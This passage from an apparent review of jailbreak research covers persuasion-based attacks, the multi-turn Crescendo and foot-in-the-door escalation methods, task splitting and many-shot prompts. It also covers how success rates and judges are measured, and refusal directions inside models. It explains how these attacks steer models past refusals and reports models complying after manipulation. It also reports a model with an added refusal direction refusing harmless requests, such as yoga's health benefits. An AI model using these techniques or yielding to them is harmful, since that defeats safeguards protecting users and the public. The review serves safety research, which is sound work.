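| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | Someone who knows nothing about AI said the model would help | A world-famous AI developer said so | 31.9% | 72.4% |
| Commitment | The request alone | The same request, after the model has called the user a "bozo" | 18.8% | 100.0% |
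| Liking | Praises humans | Praises the model | 28.3% | 49.6% |
| Reciprocity | The user spent a little time helping the model | The user spent all their time on it | 12.2% | 22.5% |
| Scarcity | The model has unlimited time to help | The model has 60 seconds | 13.2% | 85.1% |
| Social proof | 8% of models agreed to a similar request | 92% agreed | 90.4% | 95.8% |
| Unity | Few people understand the user | Few do, but the model does and feels like family | 2.1% | 46.5% |

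Every principle raised compliance with this request. But the rates for the control messages range from 2% to 90%, a wider gap than any principle produced. The control for social proof got an insult 90% of the time even though it says that most other models refused. It also says that the request is for a study and that the user doesn't mind, which may be enough to get an insult. The control for unity got fewer insults than the request alone, presumably because a person who feels misunderstood and asks for an insult sounds unhappy. Part of the apparent effect of unity may therefore be that the friendlier message doesn't sound unhappy.

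Some of these details are also good reasons to comply. Someone who says they don't mind being called a jerk is probably telling the truth, and little harm follows if they aren't. The drug request calls for more caution, and its control rates varied even more, from 0.7% to 99.9%. The famous developer's name raised compliance from 4.7% to 95.2%, while praise had no effect because the model almost always answered the control message too.

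With three further insults and two further drugs, the average effect fell to about 28 percentage points. Commitment was the most reliable principle across these additional requests, but the order of the others changed. The effect was even weaker in a pilot study that tested all seven requests on the larger GPT-4o. In 22 of the 49 combinations of request and principle, compliance was already at 100% or stayed at zero, and in the others it rose from 23% to 33%.

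The commitment test is a small escalation. The user asks the model to call them a bozo, which it does, and then asks for the slightly harsher "jerk". Meincke and colleagues predicted the effect from research showing that people try to act consistently with what they have already done. Another part of the experiment suggests that a general promise isn't enough and that the earlier request has to resemble the later one. In the control for scarcity, the user asks whether the model could help with a task, the model agrees, and the user then asks to be called a jerk. The model complied only 13.2% of the time, compared with 18.8% when there was no earlier exchange.

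### The same principles on reasoning models

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, repeated the experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reasoned before answering. They dropped the insult and asked about six regulated substances. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and message type, 126,000 in total. Because newer models often give partial answers, the judge rated compliance as none, partial or full. Persuasion raised overall compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

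| Principle | Control | Persuasive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | 23% | 45% |

The effect was positive for all 21 combinations of model and principle, and statistically significant for 19. The two versions of some messages were more closely matched than in 2025. For unity, they differed mainly in whether a stranger or the user's sister was asking. Penn Today, a University of Pennsylvania news site, reported that this change raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66% for one steroid.

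The practical danger is harder to judge. The researchers deliberately chose substances about which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, so the results are weak evidence about requests that models refuse almost every time. Also, if the published example is typical, the control for commitment was the question alone, and it succeeded 47% of the time. The messages using authority, liking, reciprocity and unity each succeeded more often than their own controls but less often than that plain question, so a user who wanted an answer would have done better to ask plainly.

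Reasoning didn't make the models immune to persuasion, though it may have helped. The models sometimes noted in their reasoning that the user was trying to flatter them, and the overall effect was smaller than in 2025. But the researchers changed the models, requests and messages at the same time, so it's unclear how much of the difference was due to reasoning.

### Escalating over several turns

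Most of these experiments put the whole attempt into one message, but a user can also approach a restricted subject gradually. To learn the ending of the novel, they might ask what the book is about, then which theme matters most in the later chapters, and then how that theme works out for the narrator. Each question goes only a little further than the last, and none mentions a spoiler.

By the last question, the conversation contains several paragraphs the model wrote about the book. As with prefix injection, the model tends to continue in the same helpful way, but here the user didn't have to dictate that text.

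*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) turned this approach into a method called Crescendo. The user starts with a general question about the subject and then asks for small changes or additions to the latest reply. Because the user refers back to the model's words, they hardly have to name the restricted content. If the model refuses, the user edits the last message and tries again, or starts a new conversation if the chat service doesn't allow editing. This removes the refusal from the conversation, where it might have made further refusals more likely.

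The Microsoft researchers first tried Crescendo by hand on ten tasks with seven models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 70B. They allowed up to four attempts per task and succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations of task and model, although a separate filter blocked the output in two of these. They then had GPT-4 conduct the conversations, with up to ten rounds in each and ten runs per request. On 50 AdvBench requests, an average of 56.2% of runs succeeded against GPT-4 and 82.6% against Gemini Pro. At least one of the ten runs succeeded for 98% of the requests against GPT-4 and for all of them against Gemini Pro.

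To see why the attack worked, Russinovich and colleagues studied a mild example on Llama 2 70B. They asked the model for a short history of English profanity, then for the history of one swear word, and finally for a paragraph "using it". They estimated compliance from the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure" instead of "I", which is how this model's refusals usually start.

| Conversation | Estimated compliance with the last request |
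| --- | --- |
| History of the word, asked alone | 36.2% |
| History of profanity, then of the word | 99.99% |
| History of the word, then the paragraph | 17.3% |
| All three requests | 99.9% |
| All three, but the last one names the word | Below 1% |

The first question greatly increased the probability of compliance, even though it was harmless. Adding the model's previous answer one sentence at a time also raised the probability, except when the added sentence described the word as controversial. No single sentence was essential, since the probability still rose to nearly 100% when the researchers removed the most influential one.

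The last row of the table is some evidence against the idea that escalation wears down a model's resistance. At the same point in the conversation, a request for the same paragraph was almost always refused when the user named the word instead of writing "it". The refusal must have depended heavily on the wording of the latest message. The researchers tested only one request on one model, and they measured the first word of the reply instead of judging whole answers, but the effect is very large.

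### A foot in the door

In psychology, the foot-in-the-door technique means making a small request before a larger one. In a 1966 experiment, people who had agreed to display a small sign about safe driving were later much more willing to put up a large, obtrusive one. Weng, Jin and colleagues (2025) based a jailbreak on this result in *Foot-In-The-Door*. A language model writes 12 requests that lead from a harmless question to the restricted one. If the target model refuses a request, the program adds an intermediate one or asks the target to bring its previous answer closer to what the user wanted.

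With three attempts per request, this method succeeded on an average of 94% of JailbreakBench requests and 91% of HarmBench requests across seven models. The paper lists GPT-4o's success rate on JailbreakBench as 88% in its table but 93% in its text, and the reported average is consistent with the 88% figure. The extra steps after a refusal mattered most for the more resistant models. Without them, the success rate fell from 98% to 59% on Llama 3 8B and from 92% to 75% on Llama 3.1 8B.

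Weng and colleagues also shortened the conversations to find out which steps mattered. The attack still worked well with only the last few steps, which were already close to the restricted request, but much less well when it jumped from the harmless early steps to the final request. They call the gradual change "self-corruption" and report that the average harmfulness of the answers rose from 2.3 out of 5 at the first step to 4.2 at the last. But the requests were designed to become more harmful too, so the rising scores don't show that the model's safety training was weakening.

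Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, generated 1,500 foot-in-the-door scenarios and tested seven models on them with and without the conversation history to isolate its effect. The history raised attack success rates by as much as 32 percentage points in the GPT family, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash was almost immune and Claude 3 Haiku resisted well but not perfectly. All of these models learned from human conversation, so such training doesn't make susceptibility to escalation unavoidable.

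Without such a comparison, a jailbreak during a conversation can look like the result of escalation when it isn't. *ADVERSA* (2026) ran five automated conversations each with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Four of the 15 led to a jailbreak, and in three of those the first message was enough. In the fourth, GPT-5.2 refused at first, then complied after the attacker reframed the request. The sample is very small, and the attacking model refused to continue three times with Gemini.

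### Dividing a task and supplying examples

In task splitting, the user divides a restricted request into harmless questions and combines the answers. Someone who wants the novel's ending could ask which characters appear in the last chapter, where it takes place and who inherits the house. These questions needn't build on one another, and the user could ask them in separate conversations. In Crescendo, by contrast, the final answer is itself restricted, and the earlier turns are meant to make the model more likely to give it.

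Under the definition in *Jailbroken*, pure task splitting may not be a jailbreak, because no single response answers the original request. The user also needs to know enough to divide the task and combine the parts. The two approaches can overlap. Weng and colleagues describe earlier attacks in which a series of innocent-looking questions gradually leads the model to an unsafe answer. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) points out that checking each message separately can miss an intention spread across several turns.

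Many-shot jailbreaking uses examples instead of gradual steps. The user fills one long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers requests it should refuse, then adds a real request at the end. Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt, an ability called in-context learning, and with enough examples the model continues the pattern by answering. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that Anil and colleagues, who identified the attack, found a power law across several models, and that the same relationship held for Llama 3.1 8B. In its simplest form, this means

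$$-\log p(n) \approx C\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where *p*(*n*) is the probability of the jailbroken response after *n* examples, and *C* and α are positive constants that depend on the model and the task. Suppose that *C* is 4 and α is 0.5. The probability is then about 2% after one example, 37% after 16 and 61% after 64. The left-hand side halves each time the number of examples quadruples, so each further example adds less than the one before.

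The power law describes the probability of one particular response, and actual success rates don't always follow it. *PANDAS* (2025) found that adding more examples didn't consistently raise success rates on models with about 8 billion parameters. The paper suggests that small models may make poor use of very long prompts, or that safety training may have targeted prompts with a certain number of examples. Russinovich and colleagues compared Crescendo with many-shot jailbreaking using 100 examples. The many-shot attack succeeded in an average of 37.0% of attempts on GPT-4, though they took the examples from an existing dataset because the original ones weren't available.

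### Does persuasion explain the results?

Meincke and colleagues call language models "parahuman", meaning that they behave as if they had human motives. They suggest that models learn from human writing that people defer to experts, return favours and treat family members more leniently, and that human feedback then rewards similar behaviour. For this explanation to hold, the social meaning of the message must cause the compliance, but the model need not feel flattered or obliged. Alternatively, these messages may work through more ordinary features, such as vocabulary or similarity to an earlier exchange, and only look like persuasion to a human reader.

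Zeng and colleagues note that the word "persuasion" appears over 1.5 million times in C4, a large collection of web text used to train models. This shows that the subject is common, but not that models respond to persuasion as people do. The matched messages from Wharton are better evidence. If the principles were only labels for arbitrary changes of wording, about half of them should have lowered compliance, yet in 2026 all seven raised it on all three models. Because the models received the same messages, we might count each principle only once, but seven increases out of seven would still happen by chance only 1 time in 128. Changing a stranger to a sister also adds almost no vocabulary, so the large effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 is hard to explain without some learned association with family.

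But the researchers also found that the size of each effect depended heavily on the message's wording, and they warn against ranking the principles. The 28,000 conversations in the first study were enough to compare 14 pairs of messages very precisely, but not to tell whether another compliment or another expert would have the same effect. If authority itself were the cause, different ways of invoking it should have broadly similar results.

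*PsychJail* (August 2026) trains an attacker to use persuasion over several turns and argues that persuasion itself produces the gains. Its attack succeeded more often than earlier methods, and its analysis found that the attacker used the techniques it claimed to use and that different models had different weaknesses. Removing parts of the training method made the attack less successful, which shows that those parts help train a good attacker but not why the target model complies. The analysis of techniques is more relevant to the claim about persuasion, but even a correctly labelled emotional appeal changes many things about a message besides its persuasiveness.

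The comparison with humans is weakest for gradual escalation. *Foot In The Door* (2024) explains the technique with self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour and try to stay consistent with them. A model that had formed such an attitude should still comply when the user names the swear word, but Llama 2 did not. Harmless early steps should also make the model more likely to grant a large final request, as the small sign did with people in the 1966 experiment. In Weng and colleagues' tests, however, those steps helped much less than recent steps that resembled the final request.

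Earlier answers in a conversation can lead a model to comply even if it didn't write them. Weng and colleagues copied conversations from one model into another, and the second model often complied. In many-shot jailbreaking, the earlier answers don't have to come from any model. In-context learning explains these results more simply than a wish to be consistent does. It also fits the insult experiment, where GPT-4o mini's calling the user a bozo gave it an example of the kind of answer the user wanted next.

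The tactics probably work for different reasons. Commitment and escalation seem to work mostly because models continue patterns, while authority and unity seem to depend at least partly on social associations that models learned from human text. We would learn more about this by testing dozens of wordings for each principle than by running thousands more conversations with the same few.

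## How success is measured

Zeng and colleagues reported that persuasion worked on 88% of requests to GPT-4, while Meincke and colleagues reported 51.3% compliance from newer reasoning models. These figures are weak evidence of which attack is stronger, because the first allows up to 120 prompts per request and the second is an average over single conversations. Published success rates can differ widely even for the same attack on the same model, because researchers choose different requests, numbers of attempts, sampling settings and judges.

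### The requests

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) investigated why models so often answered Chu and colleagues' forbidden questions without a jailbreak. One was a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which no provider's policy seems to prohibit. Of the ten questions about political activities, they found that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven might, and answering two clearly wouldn't. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but many of those successes were probably answers to permitted questions.

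Other collections have different faults. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests ask for bomb-making instructions, and that a question in Shen and colleagues' set asks whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" without listing any. Their own benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 requests that leading models refuse when asked plainly. They also required that a person with internet access could answer each request well within an hour. This makes answers easy to check, but it means the benchmark can't show whether a jailbreak provides information that is hard to find elsewhere.

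### Repeated attempts

If each attempt has the same probability *p* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after 50. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of how unequal numbers of attempts can distort a comparison. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B for their method, which varies the sampling settings, and 31% for GCG. They sampled 392 responses per request for their method but only one for GCG. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time.

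Chouldechova and colleagues then put Chu and colleagues' questions to Llama 2 7B without a jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature, and got at least one success for 83% of them. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study had scored 88%. The two studies used different judges, and many of the questions are mild, so this doesn't show that jailbreaks are useless. But a study that counts the best of 50 jailbroken responses should compare it with the best of 50 plain ones.

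Real attempts rarely follow the formula exactly, mainly because some requests are much harder than others, as the past-tense results suggested. Suppose half the requests have a 39% chance of success per attempt and the other half have a 1% chance. The average is 20%, for which the formula predicts 89% success after ten attempts. The true figure is 54%, because by then nearly all of the easy requests have succeeded but only about a tenth of the hard ones have. Attempts on the same request can also depend on one another. Twenty rewordings may share an idea that the model has learned to refuse, and an adaptive attacker chooses each attempt based on the last reply.

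Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for these differences by assuming that the requests' success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. For large *n*, the success rate is then approximately

$$1-C\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where *C* and α depend on the attack, model, judge and requests. Failures therefore become rarer much more slowly than the simple formula suggests. With 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts to within 1.7 percentage points on average. Using each request's observed rate instead was off by 12 points, partly because it treats a request that failed 100 times as one that will never succeed. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change. On GPT-4.1-mini, one attack was behind another after a single attempt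 but ahead after 15. The Beta curve doesn't always fit, however, since *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found some requests that succeeded almost every time and many that never did in 100 tries.

### Temperature, mean scores and best scores

Even at a temperature of zero, GPT-4's replies could vary between runs. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses to each of 100 requests at each of 49 settings on two Llama 2 models. The success rate for single responses stayed around 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose with temperature. Raising the temperature made many requests less likely to succeed, but it gave others that had almost no chance a small one, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries.

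Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, therefore report two numbers in their study of how jailbreaks carry over between models. They sample *m* = 10 responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6, and a judge gives response *j* a score $s_j$ between 0 and 1. They call the mean the jailbreak's strength and the highest score its success:

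$$\mu=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}s_j \qquad\qquad \delta=\max(s_1,\dots,s_m)$$

Suppose the ten scores are 0, 0, 0.1, 0, 0, 0.9, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The attack looks weak by its mean, 0.1, but strong by its best score, 0.9, which is well above the 0.5 threshold that Angell and colleagues use for a successful transfer. Researchers who sampled only one response would record a failure nine times out of ten. An attack that scored 0.4 every time would have four times the mean but would never count as a success. The best score is more relevant to a patient attacker who can recognise a good answer, while the mean is more relevant to someone who will try once or can't tell good answers from bad ones.

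### Judges and their errors

The simplest way to judge whether a jailbreak worked is to run a program that searches the response for stock refusals such as "I'm sorry" and counts any response without one as a success. Researchers also use classifiers trained to label responses, general language models with written instructions, and people. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compared several older judges with the majority vote of three experts. Phrase matching counted 23% of the failed attempts as successes, and one small classifier missed 74% of the jailbreaks.

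Suppose that the true success rate is α, that the judge recognises a share *t* of real successes, and that it wrongly counts a share *f* of failures as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected reported rate is

$$t\,\alpha+f\,(1-\alpha)$$

With *t* at 95% and *f* at 5%, a true rate of 2% is reported as 6.8%, so the judge's errors matter most for models that rarely fail. The same judge can also have different error rates on different models. In one of their examples, two models both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the reported rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if, say, *t* and *f* are 90% and 30% for the first model but 76% and 16% for the second.

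Souly and colleagues designed the StrongREJECT judge to measure how useful an answer is. A language model, GPT-4o mini in their tests, reads the original request and the response. It decides whether the response is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is on scales from 1 to 5, which the researchers convert to a range from 0 to 1. The score is

$$(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

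where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A non-refusal rated 2 for specificity and 4 for conviction gets (0.25 + 0.75)/2, or 0.5. Because the formula averages the two ratings, a completely unspecific answer could also score 0.5 if the judge found it fully convincing. Nor does the judge check the facts, so a detailed and plausible answer can score highly even if it is wrong.

To test the StrongREJECT judge, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 responses, produced with 17 jailbreaks and four models, and took the median rating for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, StrongREJECT differed from the human scores by 0.077 on average, compared with 0.090 for the HarmBench classifier and 0.580 for phrase matching. For jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the correlation with the human ranking was 0.85 for StrongREJECT and −0.39 for phrase matching.

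Newer studies confirm that the measured success rate depends heavily on the judge. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, gave four judges the same 596 responses, about 45% of which people had labelled as harmful. The published error rates imply a success rate of about 53% with the HarmBench classifier as judge, and 36%, 8% and 3% with three small general models. Gao didn't tune the instructions for the general models, which may explain some of the harm they missed. Harmless text around a harmful answer also easily misled these models.

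*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that four safety judges did only slightly better than chance when checked against 6,642 human labels. But people labelled only responses that an automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the obvious refusals. The result shows that judges are poor at sorting difficult cases, and it probably understates their accuracy on an ordinary mix of responses.

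On such a mix, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) found much better agreement with people. Mu ran six judges on 400 labelled responses, using the same underlying model for the five that needed one. StrongREJECT was right 89.5% of the time and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%. A newer method called JADES, which splits the request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, reached 92.3%. A second set excluded refusals, and only 73 of its 330 responses were successes. JailbreakBench's judge was right on 85.5% of the 330 responses, but more than a third of the successes it reported were failures. A judge that called every response a failure would have been right 78% of the time. The team behind JADES created the first set, which might have favoured their method, but JADES also came first on the second set, which another team made.

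Judging errors accumulate when a study allows many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of failed responses as successful, and these errors are independent, 20 failed attempts have an 18% chance of producing at least one false success. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after a correction for false positives. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. *The Great Pretender* (2026) notes that the judge's verdict can also vary between runs, so it is worth repeating the judging as well as the attack.

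### Answers of little use

Even a perfect judge of compliance would count some useless answers as successes. An earlier paper reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43% of the time on GPT-4, and it included a shortened answer that seemed to begin giving bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the full responses were mostly vague or incoherent. They then tested 37 jailbreaks on all 313 requests, and most had an average StrongREJECT score below 0.2 on GPT-4o. The two best methods were PAIR and a version of Zeng and colleagues' persuasion method.

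Low scores could reflect refusals, so Souly and colleagues tested separately whether jailbreaks also make models less capable. They tried the jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model trained to answer harmful requests, and on GPT-4o with harmless multiple-choice questions, so neither model had much reason to refuse. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals elsewhere tended to make the answers worse.

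Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss without relying on a judge's opinion of harmful content. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems, using either standing instructions or further training. They then jailbroke the models and checked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

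$$\text{tax}=\frac{\text{accuracy before}-\text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

The second accuracy counts only responses that gave an answer, so refusals don't affect the tax. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the school problems. PAIR produced a tax of about 91%, so only about 8% of the jailbroken answers were correct. Many-shot jailbreaking reduced accuracy very little, even though it often failed to get an answer. Across the eight attacks, success rate and tax had no clear relation, and the tax was not lower for larger models.

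For a more realistic test, the researchers reworded mathematics problems to mention subjects such as bombs, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse most of them. With PAIR, the model answered over 99% of the time. Across all the jailbreaks tested, accuracy fell by up to 26% compared with similar problems about harmless subjects such as unicorns. Accuracy can fall even if the model reasons just as well, because PAIR rewrites the prompt and may change the problem, although the researchers also tested a version told to leave the question intact.

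These results don't show that most hand-designed jailbreaks reduce a model's capabilities. Of the eight attacks, many-shot jailbreaking is the closest to a hand-designed one, and the study did not separately test personas, changes of tense or poems. The models also date from 2024, and *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* claims in its title that newer ones keep their capabilities.

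### Compliance and useful content

Most of the best-known success rates for hand-designed jailbreaks measure compliance. Wei and colleagues labeled answers by hand without considering whether they were correct, and the past-tense and poetry success rates count any response that the judges considered unsafe. Shen and colleagues gave each response a yes-or-no verdict, which can't distinguish a vague answer from a detailed one.

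Zeng and colleagues were stricter, counting an answer as a success only if it received the highest score on a five-point harmfulness scale. Persuasion also did well on StrongREJECT, which suggests that its answers often had real content. DeepInception's percentages are average harmfulness scores. *Jailbreak-Tuning* measured usefulness most directly, with StrongREJECT.

Counting compliance is enough when complying gives the user everything they asked for, as when GPT-4o mini called a user a jerk. It is less informative for Meincke and colleagues' drug requests, because a model can comply and still give a method that doesn't work.

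## What jailbreaks change inside the model

A success rate measures only how often a jailbreak works. To study how it works, researchers can record the numbers an open model computes while it reads a prompt, compare a refused request with its jailbroken version, and change some of those numbers to see whether the refusal comes back. Researchers who have done this disagree about whether different jailbreaks disturb the same part of the model's computation. Their experiments also help answer the older question of whether a jailbroken model fails to recognise a harmful request or recognises the harm and answers anyway.

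### Activations and averages

A language model processes text in layers. Each token has an activation, which is a list of numbers that each layer adds to before passing it on. Researchers often treat a concept as a direction, a fixed pattern in these numbers that is stronger when the concept applies.

The simplest way to find such a direction is to take averages. Suppose activations had only three numbers, and that two harmful requests gave (5, 1, 4) and (7, 3, 6) while two harmless ones gave (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1). The averages are (6, 2, 5) and (2, 2, 2), and subtracting the second from the first gives the difference-of-means vector, (4, 0, 3). The middle number differed between the two harmful requests, perhaps because their subjects differed, but averaging removed that difference. Lu and colleagues built the Assistant Axis in much the same way.

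Researchers compare two vectors *u* and *v* by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and with that many, two random directions are almost always close to right angles, so a similarity of 0.5 is high.

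### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used this method on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they compared the average activations just before it began replying to 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. This gave them many candidate vectors, and they kept the one with the most control over refusals and the least effect on other behaviour.

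An average difference shows only a correlation, so the researchers also tested whether the direction causes refusal. When they erased it from a model's activations, the model largely stopped refusing a set of 100 harmful requests, nearly all of which it normally declined. When they added the direction, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. These results show that the models need the direction to refuse and that adding it is enough to cause a refusal.

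Erasing the direction hardly changed scores on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics. It lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, which includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, topics close to those that models refuse to discuss.

Another result suggests that the altered models could still recognise harm. Llama 2's standard system prompt tells it to avoid harmful content. The altered 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of HarmBench requests without that prompt and 22.6% with it. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the model had lost its own tendency to refuse but could still follow instructions. To follow this one, it would need some way to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

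They describe their work as a proof that such a direction exists, not a careful study of how best to find it. A single direction may also be too simple an explanation. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) cites later work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who controlled refusals better with a space of several directions.

These interventions also don't show that jailbreak prompts work by suppressing the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues tested this for one optimised suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B. The model's activations on harmful requests normally aligned strongly with the refusal direction, and adding a random suffix didn't change that. With the optimised suffix, the alignment dropped to about the level seen for harmless requests. The attention heads that contributed most to the direction had shifted their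 attention from the request to the suffix. A fluent jailbreak has no separate suffix to attract attention, so it might work differently.

### One vector for each jailbreak

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, studied a much wider range of jailbreaks, using 26 types, mostly from Wei and colleagues' experiment, and 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked on a given model, they subtracted the model's average activation on the plain requests from its average on the jailbroken versions. The resulting jailbreak vector describes how that type of rewording changes the model's activations.

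Their main analysis covers four models that are fairly easy to jailbreak: two sizes of Vicuna, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. Within each model, all the jailbreak vectors had positive cosine similarity to one another, with averages from 0.49 to 0.66 across the four. Activations in language models can cluster in a narrow range of directions anyway, so Ball and colleagues also tested a vector for happiness and one for translating the request into Italian, which didn't work as a jailbreak. Both were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors.

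However, neither comparison vector comes from anything that closely resembles a jailbreak prompt. Many working jailbreaks are longer and more complicated than a plain request, which may explain some of their similarity. A better comparison would be an elaborate prompt full of rules and roles that fails to jailbreak the model.

Ball and colleagues then tested whether the similarity mattered by subtracting a jailbreak vector from the model's activations as it read the prompt and wrote its answer. They used up to 20 successful examples of each jailbreak type. Almost any jailbreak vector restored most refusals, which suggests that the different types work in similar ways. For example, a vector built from prefix injection made Qwen refuse a request with a nonsensical GCG string, and vectors built from GCG worked against fluent jailbreaks.

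The table shows the percentage of these previously successful jailbreaks that still worked after each kind of subtraction. It includes the three Llama models, for which Ball and colleagues had only 37 to 50 successful examples each.

| Model | Jailbreak vectors | Jailbreak vectors without harmfulness | Random vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3 | 48.0 | 66.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
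| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1 | 29.6 | 61.3 |
| MPT 7B | 4.5 | 6.6 | 71.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 58.3 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5 | 35.4 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.1 | 35.4 | 57.2 |

The random vector, used as a control, stopped between 15% and 43% of the jailbreaks by adding noise, which sometimes made the answer irrelevant. The jailbreak vectors stopped far more and usually produced a direct refusal. Subtracting them also lowered scores on a general-knowledge test, by up to 2.8 percentage points for the Vicuna models and MPT, up to 5 for the Llama models and 16 for Qwen.

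### Is the common part a loss of perceived harm?

One possibility is that the vectors all reflect harmfulness suppression, in which a jailbreak makes the model represent a request as less harmful. Ball and colleagues made a harmfulness vector by comparing each harmful request with a harmless version that kept most of its words. On every easily jailbroken model except MPT, the jailbreak vectors pointed partly in the opposite direction to the harmfulness vector. On most models, successful jailbreaks also lowered the harmfulness measured at the end of the prompt.

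The researchers then removed the harmfulness component from each jailbreak vector, which they call projecting it out. The vectors remained nearly as similar to one another as before, so they must share something else too. But as the table's third column shows, they became much worse at restoring refusals on every model except MPT. (The two newest Llama models have exactly the same figure in that column, and the same standard deviation, so one of the entries may be a mistake.)

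These two results are compatible because cosine similarity weights every component by its size, whether or not that component influences refusals. Suppose two jailbreak vectors are (−2, 4, 1) and (−2, 4, −1), where the first number represents harmfulness. Their cosine similarity is 0.90. Without the first number it is still 0.88, because most of the similarity comes from the second. But if refusals depend mainly on the first number, removing it removes most of the vectors' effect on refusals.

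Harmfulness suppression therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of why these vectors work against one another's jailbreaks. Even without harmfulness, the vectors restored more refusals than a random vector did. The size of the suppression also didn't predict how often a jailbreak succeeded. On Qwen, a role-play prompt with an evil confidant worked on over 95% of requests with a fairly small drop in harmfulness, while a jailbreak using poems produced one of the largest drops but worked much less often.

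### Predicting which prompts succeed

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, making 10,800 attempts (presumably counting the plain requests), and tested five open models from the Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Qwen families. For each model, they then trained probes, which are small classifiers that use a model's activations, to predict from the end of the prompt whether the jailbreak would succeed. Some probes were linear, meaning they took a weighted sum of the activations, and others were small neural networks that could detect more complicated patterns.

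For attack methods seen in training, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% on the other two, where guessing would have scored 50%. So even before the model writes a word, its activations contain information about whether a jailbreak will succeed.

The researchers next held out each of the ten most successful jailbreak methods in turn, trained probes on the rest and tested them on the held-out method. Depending on the type of probe, average accuracy was 74–79% on Ministral but only 41–64% on the other four models. Many individual probes did worse than guessing. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt.

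The probes may also predict new methods poorly because some of their accuracy comes from recognising the methods they were trained on. Suppose that one method works 90% of the time and another 10%. A probe that has only learned to tell the two apart will be right 90% of the time, but it will have no basis for predicting whether a third will work. Success rates in this study did vary widely, and on Ministral the median method worked 26% of the time and the best over 90%. If the probes relied on recognising methods, their failure on new ones is weak evidence about how those methods work.

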